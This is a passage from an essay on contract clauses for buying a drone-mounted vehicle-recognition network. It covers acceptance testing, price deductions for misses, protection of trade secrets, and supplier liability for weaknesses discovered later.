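Even with retests limited to two, a network that actually misses 5 per cent of trucks has up to a 14 per cent chance of passing Clause 1 by luck.

A price formula avoids a dispute over how much to deduct for a shortfall. Suppose the contract reduces the price by 6 per cent for each percentage point, or part of one, by which the measured miss rate exceeds 4 per cent. A final miss rate of 5.8 per cent then costs the supplier 12 per cent of the price, or €240,000. The formula is arbitrary, but both sides can calculate the deductions before they sign. For a system that cues a weapon, a discount doesn't make the extra errors acceptable, so the contract should allow only correction and rejection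 as remedies.

The contract should also state that these clauses prevail over the supplier's standard licence, which may offer the software with no promise of performance. GSA's clause similarly overrides a contractor's commercial agreements, and Mondaq expects the industry to keep objecting to it.

### What the supplier will object to

The most obvious objection to these clauses is their cost. Twelve flights with 30 tracked vehicles are expensive, and so are thousands of photographs from foggy days. Under the EU template, the supplier gets no extra fee for work that the clauses require unless the parties agree otherwise, so bidders will add the expense to their prices, and a small company may not bid at all. It would be fair for the buyer to pay for the first round, since it chose the tests, and for the supplier to pay for rounds that follow a failure. The EU rule on audit fees follows similar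 logic. The buyer can also publish a practice set of a few hundred photographs, so that a company can find out cheaply whether it has any chance of passing.

The army could save money by dropping Clause 2, since its haze is a simplified version of the fog in Clause 1. The proof it requires is worth keeping only if the army has a use for a guarantee that covers every haze strength, for example in a safety case.

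The supplier will also want to protect its weights and training methods. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a trade secret exception, written notice and time to correct a breach before termination among the points in GSA's June draft that matter to contractors. The supplier does not have to give the army ownership of the model or disclose its secrets to the army for testing. The laboratory can run the verifier on a computer with no network connection, report only the results, and keep its copy of the weights under seal. If the supplier refuses that, it can run the verifier on its own premises while the tester watches and checks the file's fingerprint. Vought allows vendors to run tests themselves if the agency monitors them closely and, where practicable, gets enough detail to reproduce the results.

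Secrecy also makes it harder for the supplier to correct errors, because the supplier isn't allowed to see them. The tester can disclose the height, visibility and vehicle type for every miss, plus 20 of the photographs, and then permanently remove those photographs from the test set.

The strongest objection is that no supplier can promise to resist unknown attacks, but the three clauses don't require this. Suppose somebody discovers in 2029 that a strip of reflective tape on a truck's roof makes the network label it a car. No supplier could have tested for this in 2026, and none could price an unlimited promise to resist whatever an enemy invents. The only deliberate deception the clauses test is the nets in Clause 3, so an army that expects attacks on the image data itself needs a separate clause for them.

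The supplier is still the company best placed to retrain the network when the tape appears. The contract can require the supplier to report a newly discovered weakness within seven days, as GSA does for changes that make a model worse, and to offer a correction at a daily rate agreed in advance. The correction should be free if the supplier knew of the weakness when it signed. A cap on liability is also reasonable. FedScoop reports that GSA limits a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause to 25 per cent of the affected order. That would be €500,000 here if the order is for the full price. The army could accept that cap for the cost of withdrawing the drones from service, but it should exclude the refund for a failed acceptance test.
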